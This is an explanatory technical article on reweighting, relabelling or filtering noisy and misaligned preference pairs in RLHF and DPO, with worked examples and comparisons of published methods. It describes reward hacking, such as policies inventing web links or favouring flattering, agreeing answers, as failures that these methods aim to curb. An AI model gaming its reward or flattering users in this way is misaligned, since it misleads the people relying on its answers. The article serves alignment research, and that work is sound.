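# Downweighting misaligned training samples in preference learning

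## What preference learning is and what it means to downweight a sample

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads a prompt with two or more answers and picks the best one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those picked. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learnt to predict text from a very large collection, partly because people find it easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one. Some of the comparisons contain mistakes, and others reward qualities that the developer did not want. One proposed defence is to score each training sample and downweight the suspect ones, which means multiplying their contribution to the training loss (the number that training minimises) by a smaller factor than other samples get.

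### From comparisons to a trained model

The basic unit of data in preference learning is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected a widely used set of these pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 adversarial ones. Workers could also record how strongly they preferred the reply they picked. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal, in effect giving the dropped comparisons a weight of zero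 and the rest a weight of one.

Most methods turn such pairs into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores decides how often one answer beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

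A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write y_w for the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). The loss on one pair is then

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. Bai and colleagues checked the probabilities that come out of this procedure against what crowdworkers chose. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted the frequencies very well, and those trained on the mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident.

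The reward model then replaces the human rater. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. It generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), where π_θ is the policy with parameters θ and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

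Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The objective just given has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

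where π(y|x) is the probability that a policy gives to answer y on prompt x. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The expression inside σ is the margin, which measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference and multiplied by β. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.14 and the loss is 0.626.

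Weighted training multiplies the loss on each pair i, ℓ_i, by a weight w_i, so it minimises the sum of w_i ℓ_i instead of the sum of ℓ_i. In DPO, the gradient already gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, and w_i multiplies that existing weight. The scorer is whatever supplies w_i, such as a classifier, a reward model, a language model used as a judge, or the policy's own loss.

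### Reward hacking and poor generalisation

Developers hope that weighting will reduce two failures, which have different causes.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They also proved that hacking is very hard to rule out. If every possible policy is allowed, a proxy is safe by their definition only when it or the true reward is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy it is compared with. By that test, a policy that pads its answers but still serves people better than the base policy is not hacking. The survey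 by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, uses the term more loosely and counts padding and flattery among the most common forms.

In the Anthropic data, for example, Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often chose replies with web links that did not work. A reward model fitted to those choices may learn to score a link highly whether or not it works, and a policy trained against that reward model can then raise its score by inventing links. The same team looked for hacking by splitting its data in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimising a policy against one of the two. The two reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. This test catches a policy that exploits the quirks of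 one reward model, but it would miss the dead links because crowdworkers from the same pool labelled both halves.

A model generalises when it applies what it learnt in training to inputs it did not see there. Bai and colleagues also give an example of poor generalisation. For a prompt asking how the US presidential election works, the reward models scored a fluent reply with wrong figures for the electoral college far higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. Anthropic researchers had written the fluent reply by hand, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models, which may explain the error.

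In the election case, a reward model misjudged unfamiliar text, and no policy was being optimised for a high score. Reward hacking requires that optimisation, and it can happen even on prompts in the training set. The two failures combine when strong optimisation drives a policy towards answers unlike any the reward model has seen, because the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes on those answers. The difference matters for weighting because a lower weight can reduce the influence of a comparison that an answer won because of a dead link, but it cannot add the hand-written falsehoods that the training set lacked.

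### Four kinds of misaligned sample

A misaligned sample is a training example that pushes the model away from the intended values, whatever the cause. At least four kinds of example fit this definition.

The simplest kind of misaligned sample has a swapped label, where the rater or the software recorded the worse answer as the winner. Disagreement between raters roughly indicates how common such errors could be. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The other 37% are not all errors, since people also differ honestly about which answer is better.

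A near-tie labelled as a clear win is a different problem from a swapped label. Neither answer is much better, so the label is close to random, but the loss treats it as a clear preference. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, distinguish near-ties from swapped labels by the gap in reward score between the chosen and the rejected answer. In the safety dataset they examined, swapped pairs have a negative gap, while a large share of all pairs have a gap near zero. They argue that robust training methods have usually applied the same correction to both, although a near-tie is not wrong and does not need to be reversed.

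In other samples, the problem is the answers, which come from a source that does not match the target distribution, the distribution of answers that people with the intended values would prefer. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training data as a mixture in which, for each prompt, a fraction α of the answers comes from the target distribution and the rest from other sources, such as various language models. Even when a pair of machine-written answers is labelled correctly, it can still teach the habits of the machine that wrote both. Labels from an AI judge add a separate problem, since they can differ systematically from human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses both problems. It uses a small human-labelled set to correct the bias in a large AI-labelled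 one, and adds a density ratio (how much more probable an answer is under one source than under the other) in case the two sets drew their answers from different sources.

The hardest kind of misaligned sample to spot is one whose label correctly records a preference for a shortcut, as when a rater prefers an answer because it is flattering. Flattery is a spurious feature, meaning a property that goes with good answers in training but does not make them good. A second rater would probably reverse a swapped label and could choose either answer in a near-tie, but one who shared the first rater's taste for flattery would choose the same answer.

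Researchers disagree about how common such preferences are. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and found that agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors of which answer won, although truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how a preference for agreement enters a Bradley-Terry reward. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups, and the sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning (the log-odds of a probability p is log[p/(1 − p)]). A few comparisons that strongly favour correction can therefore outweigh many that narrowly favour agreement. They then took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer,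 generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they drew several replies per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of draws on those prompts and fell on the others.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the human choices themselves and found a weaker preference for validating answers. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user's claim. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people chose the less validating answer from the share in which they chose the more validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) and 1.5 in Community Alignment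 (annotators in five countries). Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

These results can both be true, since a preference that is modest on average can still be strong on particular prompts. But any scorer that treats agreement as the fault would downweight many samples in which agreeing was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest grouping the data by whether the user's claim is valid, then auditing and reweighting the groups so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where correction is needed.

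### The range of treatments

The mildest treatment is a soft weight, a number between zero and one that keeps the sample in the data but reduces its influence on training. Zhu and colleagues also allow weights above one. They use the outputs of trained classifiers to compute a calibration score, which estimates how well a sample matches the target distribution, and use that score as the weight. It can range from zero to the number of answers per prompt, so it strengthens samples that match well and weakens those that match badly. Removal, or filtering, is the case where the weight is zero.

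Other methods change the label. Let ℓ→ be the loss on a pair as recorded and ℓ← the loss with the two answers exchanged. The two can be combined into a mixed loss, (1 − m)ℓ→ + mℓ←, where m = 0 keeps the label, a small m softens it, m = 0.5 treats the pair as a tie, and m = 1 swaps the label. Liu and colleagues use a mixture of this kind for pairs whose labels they suspect are swapped. They apply it to a few pairs in each batch, within a fixed budget, and only after the first 30% of training, because the policy's margins are unreliable before then. For near-ties, they keep the label and pull extreme losses down towards a threshold.

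A penalty changes the reward but not the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, with the right λ, this makes the smallest change to the trained policy that stops training from increasing such agreement. The proof assumes a detector that reliably identifies agreement, and they warn that a policy optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. Reinforcement learning also allows screening, which drops a flagged answer from the update instead of penalising it.

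### A worked example

Suppose an honest answer wins 60 of 100 comparisons with a flattering one. Training fits p, the probability that the honest answer wins, by minimising −60 log p − 40 log(1 − p). The minimum is at p = 60/100 = 0.60. In the Bradley-Terry model, this means the honest answer's score is log(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the flattering answer's.

If each of the 40 comparisons instead gets a weight of 0.25, together they count as 10, the total falls to 70, and the fitted preference for honesty rises to 60/70, or about 0.86. The effect of the other treatments can be calculated the same way.

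| Treatment of the 40 | Counts for honesty | Counts for flattery | Fitted preference for honesty | Score lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Weight of 0.25 | 60 | 10 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| Label softened to a tie | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Removal | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | no limit |
| Label swapped | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | no limit |

Removing or swapping the labels that prefer the flattering answer leaves no comparison that favors it, so the loss keeps falling as the honest answer's score lead grows, and only the limits of training stop that growth. A penalty of log 4, or about 1.39 points, on the flattering answer would match the weight of 0.25 exactly. Softening all 100 labels equally, by giving a tenth of each comparison's count to the losing answer, lowers the fitted preference for the honest answer to 0.58.

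All the gains in the table depend on the scorer correctly identifying the 40 wins for flattery. If it flags 40 comparisons at random, about 24 of them will be wins for honesty and 16 wins for flattery, and a weight of 0.25 leaves the fitted preference unchanged at 42/70, or 0.60. If the scorer is biased toward flattery and flags 40 of the honest wins, the same weight lowers the preference for honesty to 30/70, about 0.43, and training on the weighted data favours the flattering answer.

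## What theory says weighting does

The weight that DPO already gives each pair appears in the gradient of its loss. For a pair with margin z, the loss is ℓ→ = −log σ(z), and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇ℓ→ = −β · σ(−z) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the size of the update is proportional to σ(−z), where z is the pair's margin. This weight equals the probability the policy currently gives to the opposite label. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so every pair gets a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair with a margin of 2 gets 0.12, and one with a margin of −2 gets 0.88.

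If all the labels are right, this rule focuses training on what the policy has not yet learned. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that it can also amplify mistakes. Suppose that training on mostly correct labels has taught the policy to favour the better of two answers by a margin of 2. The pair gets a weight of 0.12 if it is labelled correctly, but swapping the label changes the margin to −2 and the weight to 0.88, so the wrong label affects training about seven times as strongly as the correct one would.

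Liang and colleagues also worked out where this leads if every label has the same probability ε of being swapped, whatever the prompt and the answers. This ε is the flip rate. If the better answer truly wins with probability p, it wins in the recorded data with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and DPO, given enough data, learns q. With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.20, q is 0.74, and the score lead of the better answer falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Random swaps at a rate below one half weaken a preference but do not reverse it. A systematic error, such as a taste for flattery, can push q below one half and reverse the order.

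The DPO loss can itself serve as the scorer, with the highest-loss pairs trusted least. The scorer has to be applied before training has finished, when the policy's probabilities are still a distance δ from their final values. Liang and colleagues proved that a correct pair is certain to have a lower loss than a swapped one only if δ is below (1 − 2ε)/2 · (p₁ + p₂ − 1), where ε is the flip rate and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the true labels on the two pairs. With a flip rate of 30% and answers that truly win 60% of the time, δ must be under 4 percentage points. The loss is therefore least reliable as a scorer when labels are noisy and comparisons are close.

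### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, the training loss can take it into account. The policy gives the recorded label a probability of σ(z), but if a fraction ε of labels are swapped, that label should turn up with probability (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). Training could minimise the negative logarithm of this mixture. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show by Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) that the result is never larger than

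(1 − ε)ℓ→ + εℓ←

This is the softened label described earlier, with m, the share of the exchanged loss ℓ←, set to the flip rate. Practitioners call it conservative DPO (cDPO).

The gradient weight in cDPO is σ(−z) − ε. It reaches zero when the policy gives the recorded label a probability of 1 − ε, and beyond that point it pushes the margin back down. With ε = 0.2, training stops raising a margin at 1.39, where that probability is 80%. This limits how far any one label can move the policy, but the limit applies to right and wrong labels alike. Softening the labels also adds to the distortion caused by the swaps. In the example above, swapping reduced a true preference of 0.90 to 0.74, and softening reduces it further to 0.64.

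Chowdhury and colleagues therefore looked for a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Call it L→ for a pair as recorded and L← for the same pair with its label exchanged. If ℓ→ is the loss under the true label, the average over possible swaps has to satisfy

(1 − ε)L→ + εL← = ℓ→ and (1 − ε)L← + εL→ = ℓ←

Solving the two equations gives the loss of Robust DPO:

L→ = [(1 − ε)ℓ→ − εℓ←] / (1 − 2ε)

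Where cDPO adds a share of the exchanged loss, Robust DPO subtracts one, which removes the average effect of the swaps.

For a pair with a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, the loss is 0.313 as labelled and 1.313 with the labels exchanged, so the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6, or about −0.02. If the data had the labels swapped, the corrected loss would be 1.65. Labels are correct 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or about 0.313, which is the clean loss. The uncorrected DPO loss would average 0.513.

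Robust DPO does not downweight suspect samples. Its gradient weight is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is DPO's weight plus a constant that every pair receives. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this makes updates on swapped pairs more aggressive in the wrong direction. They argue that correct pairs receive the same increase and outnumber the swapped ones, so the policy moves faster in the right direction on average. The constant also makes the weights more equal. At a flip rate of 0.2, a swapped pair with a margin of −2 has 2.7 times the gradient weight of a correct pair with a margin of 2, compared with about seven times under DPO.

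This averaging works only if correct and swapped pairs affect the same parameters. The weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so the loss on a single pair has no minimum. A model large enough to memorise each pair separately could keep raising every recorded margin, including those of the swapped pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main guarantee for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities depend on a fixed set of features, so pairs share parameters. For neural networks, their error bound does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

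The correction also breaks down as the flip rate ε approaches one half, because it divides by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 0.45, the pair with a margin of 1 has a corrected loss of −4.19 if its label is right and 5.81 if its label is swapped. The average is still 0.313, but it now comes from two large values that nearly cancel, and a small dataset will seldom contain them in the right proportion. In the guarantee by Chowdhury and colleagues, the error grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with its square. That means 2.8 times as many samples as with clean data at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. At 0.5 the labels carry no information about the preferences, so no correction can work.

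Assuming one flip rate for the whole dataset also causes errors. *RE-PO* objects to treating all labels as equally reliable, citing annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile raters. Suppose that the better answer truly wins 75% of the time everywhere, that careful raters label half the pairs without flipping any labels, and that careless raters flip 40% of the labels on the other half. The average flip rate is 20%. Correcting the whole dataset at that rate gives a preference of 0.92 for the careful raters' pairs, which needed no correction, and 0.58 for the careless raters' pairs, which needed a larger one to reach 0.75.

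Developers usually do not know even the average flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that it is known and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Liang and colleagues object that Robust DPO tolerates noise only if the assumed rate is exactly right. The flip rate also does not identify what is wrong with a label. In the earlier example, where the honest answer won 60 comparisons and the flattering one won 40, correcting for a flip rate of 0.2 raises the fitted preference for honesty from 0.60 to 0.67. If the honest answer had won only 40, the same correction would have lowered that preference from 0.40 to 0.33.

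### Reducing the weight of pairs the policy orders the other way

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, needs no flip rate. It changes the shape of the gradient weight, so that the weight falls again when the margin is very negative:

w = [4α / (1 + α)²] · σ(−z) · (1 + ασ(z))

The factor in square brackets keeps the largest weight at 1, and a larger α means stronger suppression. The main experiments use α = 14, which gives a pair almost the full weight at a margin of zero, a weight of 0.59 at a margin of −2, and 0.31 at a margin of −4.

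The loss that produces this weight is a mixture of the DPO loss and a second term, σ(−z), which counts α times as much. The second term makes the method tolerant of swaps, and a short calculation shows why. With a flip rate of ε, its average is

(1 − ε)σ(−z) + εσ(z) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−z)

The swaps add a constant to the expression and shrink the rest of it, but the same margin minimises it for any flip rate below one half. The DPO loss lacks this property because it grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative, so a few badly misordered pairs can dominate the total loss.

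The drawback of that tolerance is that the second term alone is smallest when the policy is completely certain of whichever answer wins more than half the time. With 60 honest and 40 flattering wins, minimizing that term would drive the preference for honesty to 1.00, and with the numbers reversed, to zero. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss in the mixture partly for this reason, since softer preferences might prevent the policy from discriminating against minorities.

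ROPO also filters, and its objective makes the filter all-or-nothing. Liang and colleagues let each weight range from zero to one, fix the sum of the weights in advance, and minimise the weighted loss over both the weights and the policy. The best solution gives weight one to the pairs with the lowest losses and zero to the rest, because moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss one always reduces the total. Their algorithm alternates between training the policy and choosing which pairs to keep. Neither step can raise the weighted loss, which cannot fall below zero, so the loss converges. This does not establish that the discarded labels were wrong.

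The developer also has to choose how much to discard. Liang and colleagues recommend 20% and warn that a fixed share may remove too much or too little when the true noise rate is unknown. A discarded pair may contain a useful prompt, such as one written to counter occupational discrimination. ROPO therefore generates new answers to the discarded prompts, pairs them with the original answers, which it treats as rejected, and adds the pair with the lowest loss back to the data.

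### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization starts from the worry that the training data may not represent the situations in which people will use the model. Instead of minimising the average loss on the data, it considers every distribution within a set distance of them and minimises the loss under the worst one:

minimise over θ the maximum over Q of E_Q[ℓ], where Q lies within distance η of the training data

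Here E_Q[ℓ] is the average loss under the distribution Q. If KL divergence measures the distance, the worst distribution multiplies each sample's share of the data by a factor proportional to e^(ℓ/τ), where τ shrinks as the permitted distance grows. The ordinary form of the method therefore upweights the samples with the highest losses.

Giving the most weight to high-loss samples is useful when the high losses come from people who are underrepresented in the data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a training population in which most people share one set of preferences. Ordinary DPO favours the majority's preferred answer and will do badly if the model's eventual users have different tastes. The paper proposes training against a set of possible preference models instead. But if the high losses come from swapped labels,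 the same principle gives the most weight to the errors.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, borrow this framework for a method called Dr. DPO, but with the opposite sign. Their general definition maximises the loss over nearby distributions, as above. Their objective for preference pairs instead maximises the log-likelihood h = log σ(z), which is the negative of the loss. The solution is

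L = −β′ log E[e^(h/β′)]

in which each pair gets an extra weight proportional to e^(h/β′). Since h is high when the loss is low, the method favours pairs that the policy already orders as labelled. The parameter β′ controls how strongly it does so, and a smaller β′ means stronger selection.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with one correct pair whose loss is 0.1 and one swapped pair whose loss is 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives the correct pair a weight of about 2 and the swapped pair a weight of about 0. The ordinary method with τ = 0.1 would reverse these weights.

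The Dr. DPO objective selects the nearby distribution on which the policy does best, although Wu and colleagues describe their weights as a worst case. In the example, the average DPO loss is 0.55 and the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17. By Jensen's inequality, the Dr. DPO loss can never exceed the average DPO loss. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not bound the loss on every nearby distribution, since the unweighted dataset is one of them. Dr. DPO can be expected to help because swapped pairs tend to have high losses, but this has to be true of the dataset being used.

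At the default setting of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO is closely related to ROPO. The factor e^h equals σ(z), so the loss becomes −log E[σ(z)]. Over a whole dataset, the policy that minimises this loss also minimises the average of σ(−z), the swap-tolerant term in ROPO. Dr. DPO at this setting therefore has the same tolerance of random swaps and the same tendency towards certainty. In the 60/40 case, it gives a preference for honesty of 1.00 at β′ = 1, 0.69 at β′ = 2, and 0.60 at very large β′, which matches ordinary DPO.

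The table compares the gradient weights of the five methods, with the flip rate set to 0.2 for cDPO and Robust DPO, α to 14 for ROPO and β′ to 1 for Dr. DPO. Each entry is a method's weight divided by its weight for a pair with zero margin, which makes the methods comparable.

| Margin of the pair | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.27 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
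| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 2.27 | 1.46 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| −4 | 1.96 | 2.61 | 1.58 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Only ROPO and Dr. DPO reduce the influence of pairs that the policy strongly orders against their labels. Both give the most weight to pairs with margins near zero, so neither downweights near-ties labelled as clear wins. Neither can distinguish mislabelled pairs from correctly labelled ones at the start of training, so both depend on the policy first learning the right pattern from the majority of pairs.

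A negative margin can also mean that the label is correct and the policy has not yet learnt to match it. Liang and colleagues concede that DPO's more aggressive weighting may be useful on clean data, though they consider such data rare. Whether to upweight or downweight high-loss pairs therefore depends on why their losses are high, and one cannot tell from the loss alone whether a pair is an error, a hard case or a minority view.

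Wu and colleagues separately consider low-quality text in the data that trained the reference policy. They point out that DPO's underlying objective, which maximises reward within a limited KL divergence from the reference policy, already resembles their version of robust optimization. The best β is proportional to 1/√η, where η is the permitted distance from the reference policy. A poor reference policy requires a wider search around it, and so a smaller β. In their tests, lowering β did not make up for swapped labels, so they added β′.

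### Comparisons that the data barely cover

The methods so far look for wrong labels, but preference learning can go wrong even if every rater reports an honest preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is one point lower than another's still wins about 27% of their comparisons. These results average out over hundreds of comparisons. But if the data contain only one comparison for an answer and the worse answer wins it, the policy learns only the wrong ranking.

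*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two failures caused by sparse data and calls both reward hacking. In Type I, a poor answer with few comparisons wins by chance, and training makes it too probable. In Type II, a good answer with few comparisons loses by chance, and training makes it too improbable, even though the starting model rightly favoured it. Type II leaves the trained model worse than the starting model, so it also counts as hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

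DPO can provably fail in two ways in a deliberately small setting with one prompt, three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, the best answer appears in most of the data and a poor answer appears once. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO learns a policy whose expected reward is more than 0.15 below the best available, however large the dataset and whatever the value of β. In the Type II case, the starting policy is already the best one, and training lowers its expected reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Several variants of DPO fail in the same way.

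The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it does not depend on how much evidence supports a move away from the reference. Rashidinejad and Tian note that a stronger penalty can also stop the policy from learning preferences that the data support well.

Their remedy for Type I, called POWER, trains the policy against a pessimistic reward. This reward is chosen, from those that fit the comparisons, to make the policy look bad relative to a baseline, such as the chosen answers in the data. Giving a low reward to an answer with a single win barely worsens the fit, but giving one to an answer with hundreds of wins worsens it a lot. The policy therefore gains little by favouring answers that few comparisons support.

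POWER also rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers, as measured by a weighted entropy, −Σ w(y)π(y) log π(y). These weights belong to answers and are not the sample weights discussed so far. Rashidinejad and Tian set w(y) to one divided by the answer's length, which discourages long answers. The whole construction reduces to a single loss resembling DPO's, with log-probabilities divided by length and an extra term, scaled by a parameter η, that raises the probability of chosen answers. (This η is unrelated to the distance in distributionally robust optimization.)

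In the Type I example, POWER finds the best policy if η exceeds 4.72/(N − 4.72), where N is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.05. More generally, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This guarantee doesn't help in the Type II example, where the data barely cover the good answer and POWER still loses more than 0.2 of the expected reward at every setting of η.

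For Type II they add dynamic labels, and the combined method is POWER-DL. Each comparison starts with its recorded label, l = 1. As training proceeds, the label moves towards the value that would make the gradient zero given what the policy currently believes. Let d be the policy's score gap between two answers, a the observed share of comparisons that the first one wins, and b = 1 − a. The label that stops the gradient is

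l̄ = [σ(d) − b] / (a − b)

and at each step the new label is (1 − γ)l + γl̄, where γ sets the speed. If the first answer wins 80% of the comparisons and the policy is still indifferent, then l̄ = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.5, and the label drifts from 1 towards 0.5.

The policy moves towards the data at a speed proportional to how often the comparison occurs, while the label moves towards the policy at a speed set by γ. When a comparison is rare, the label comes to match the policy early, so the gradient vanishes and the policy stays near its starting point. When a comparison is common, the policy gets close to the observed frequency before the label has moved far. Rashidinejad and Tian prove a version of both statements.

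Solving their equations for the 80% example shows how gradual the change is. Starting from 0.50, the policy's preference ends at 0.51 if the policy moves at a tenth of the label's speed, at 0.56 if the speeds are equal, at 0.71 if the policy is ten times as fast, and at 0.79 if it is a hundred times as fast. The effect is a soft weight that depends on the amount of evidence and needs no external scorer. But the proof treats each pair of answers separately and counts how often it occurs. In a language model's dataset, most pairs occur only once, so the amount of evidence for a preference depends on how the model generalises between similar answers, which the proof does not describe.

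Rashidinejad and Tian tested the methods on Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, with prompts from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In one set-up, they used the existing pairs. In the other, they started from the model's instruction-tuned version, generated new answers with it and had a reward model choose the best and the worst. The table shows length-adjusted percentage win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

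| Training data | DPO | ROPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing pairs | 18.5 | 21.2 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, new pairs | 40.9 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, existing pairs | 22.5 | 22.9 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, new pairs | 44.2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

The largest gain over DPO is 13 points, but POWER alone accounts for 11 of them, and POWER differs from DPO in several ways, including its treatment of length. The fairest measure of the moving labels' effect is the gap between the last two columns, about 2 to 3.6 points. However, without the adjustment for length, ROPO beats POWER-DL by 45.6 to 43.8 in the last setting. These experiments support the method more than the explanation for it, because a win rate does not show whether the gains came from the sparsely covered answers.

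### How much an imperfect scorer achieves

An external scorer avoids some of these difficulties because it can score a pair by its content instead of its loss or rarity, but it also makes mistakes. In the example of 60 honest and 40 flattering wins, a perfect scorer that gave each flattering win a weight of 0.25 raised the preference for honesty from 0.60 to 0.86.

An imperfect scorer might catch half of the 40 flattering wins and wrongly flag a tenth of the 60 honest ones. The 20 flattering wins it catches count as 5 and the 20 it misses count in full, for a total of 25. The 6 honest wins it flags count as 1.5 and the other 54 count in full, for a total of 55.5. The fitted preference for honesty is 55.5/80.5, or about 0.69, so this scorer achieves roughly a third of the improvement a perfect one would.

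In general, if the scorer catches a share c of the bad samples, wrongly flags a share f of the good ones and gives flagged samples a weight w, it multiplies the odds of the good answer by

[1 − f(1 − w)] / [1 − c(1 − w)]

The table applies this formula to several scorers.

| Flattering wins flagged | Honest wins flagged | Preference for honesty, weight of 0.25 | Preference for honesty, removal |
|---|---|---|---|
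| All | None | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 50% | None | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In this example, missed samples matter more than false alarms. Eliminating every false alarm would raise the preference from 0.69 only to 0.71, while catching 90% of the flattering wins would raise it to 0.81. Removing the flagged samples altogether does not make up for poor detection. It gives a preference of 0.73, because the 20 flattering wins that the scorer missed stay in the data at full weight. When the scorer flags honest wins more often than flattering ones, as in the last row, removal does more harm than a soft weight.

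## What theory says weighting cannot repair

Even if a scorer caught every wrong label in a dataset and gave it no weight, the policy could still learn to favour length or flattery, because correct labels can reward those features too. Weights can also lose their effect in a large network that trains long enough to fit every sample. Weighting also reduces the information the developer gets from the same data.

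### Spurious features in correctly labelled data

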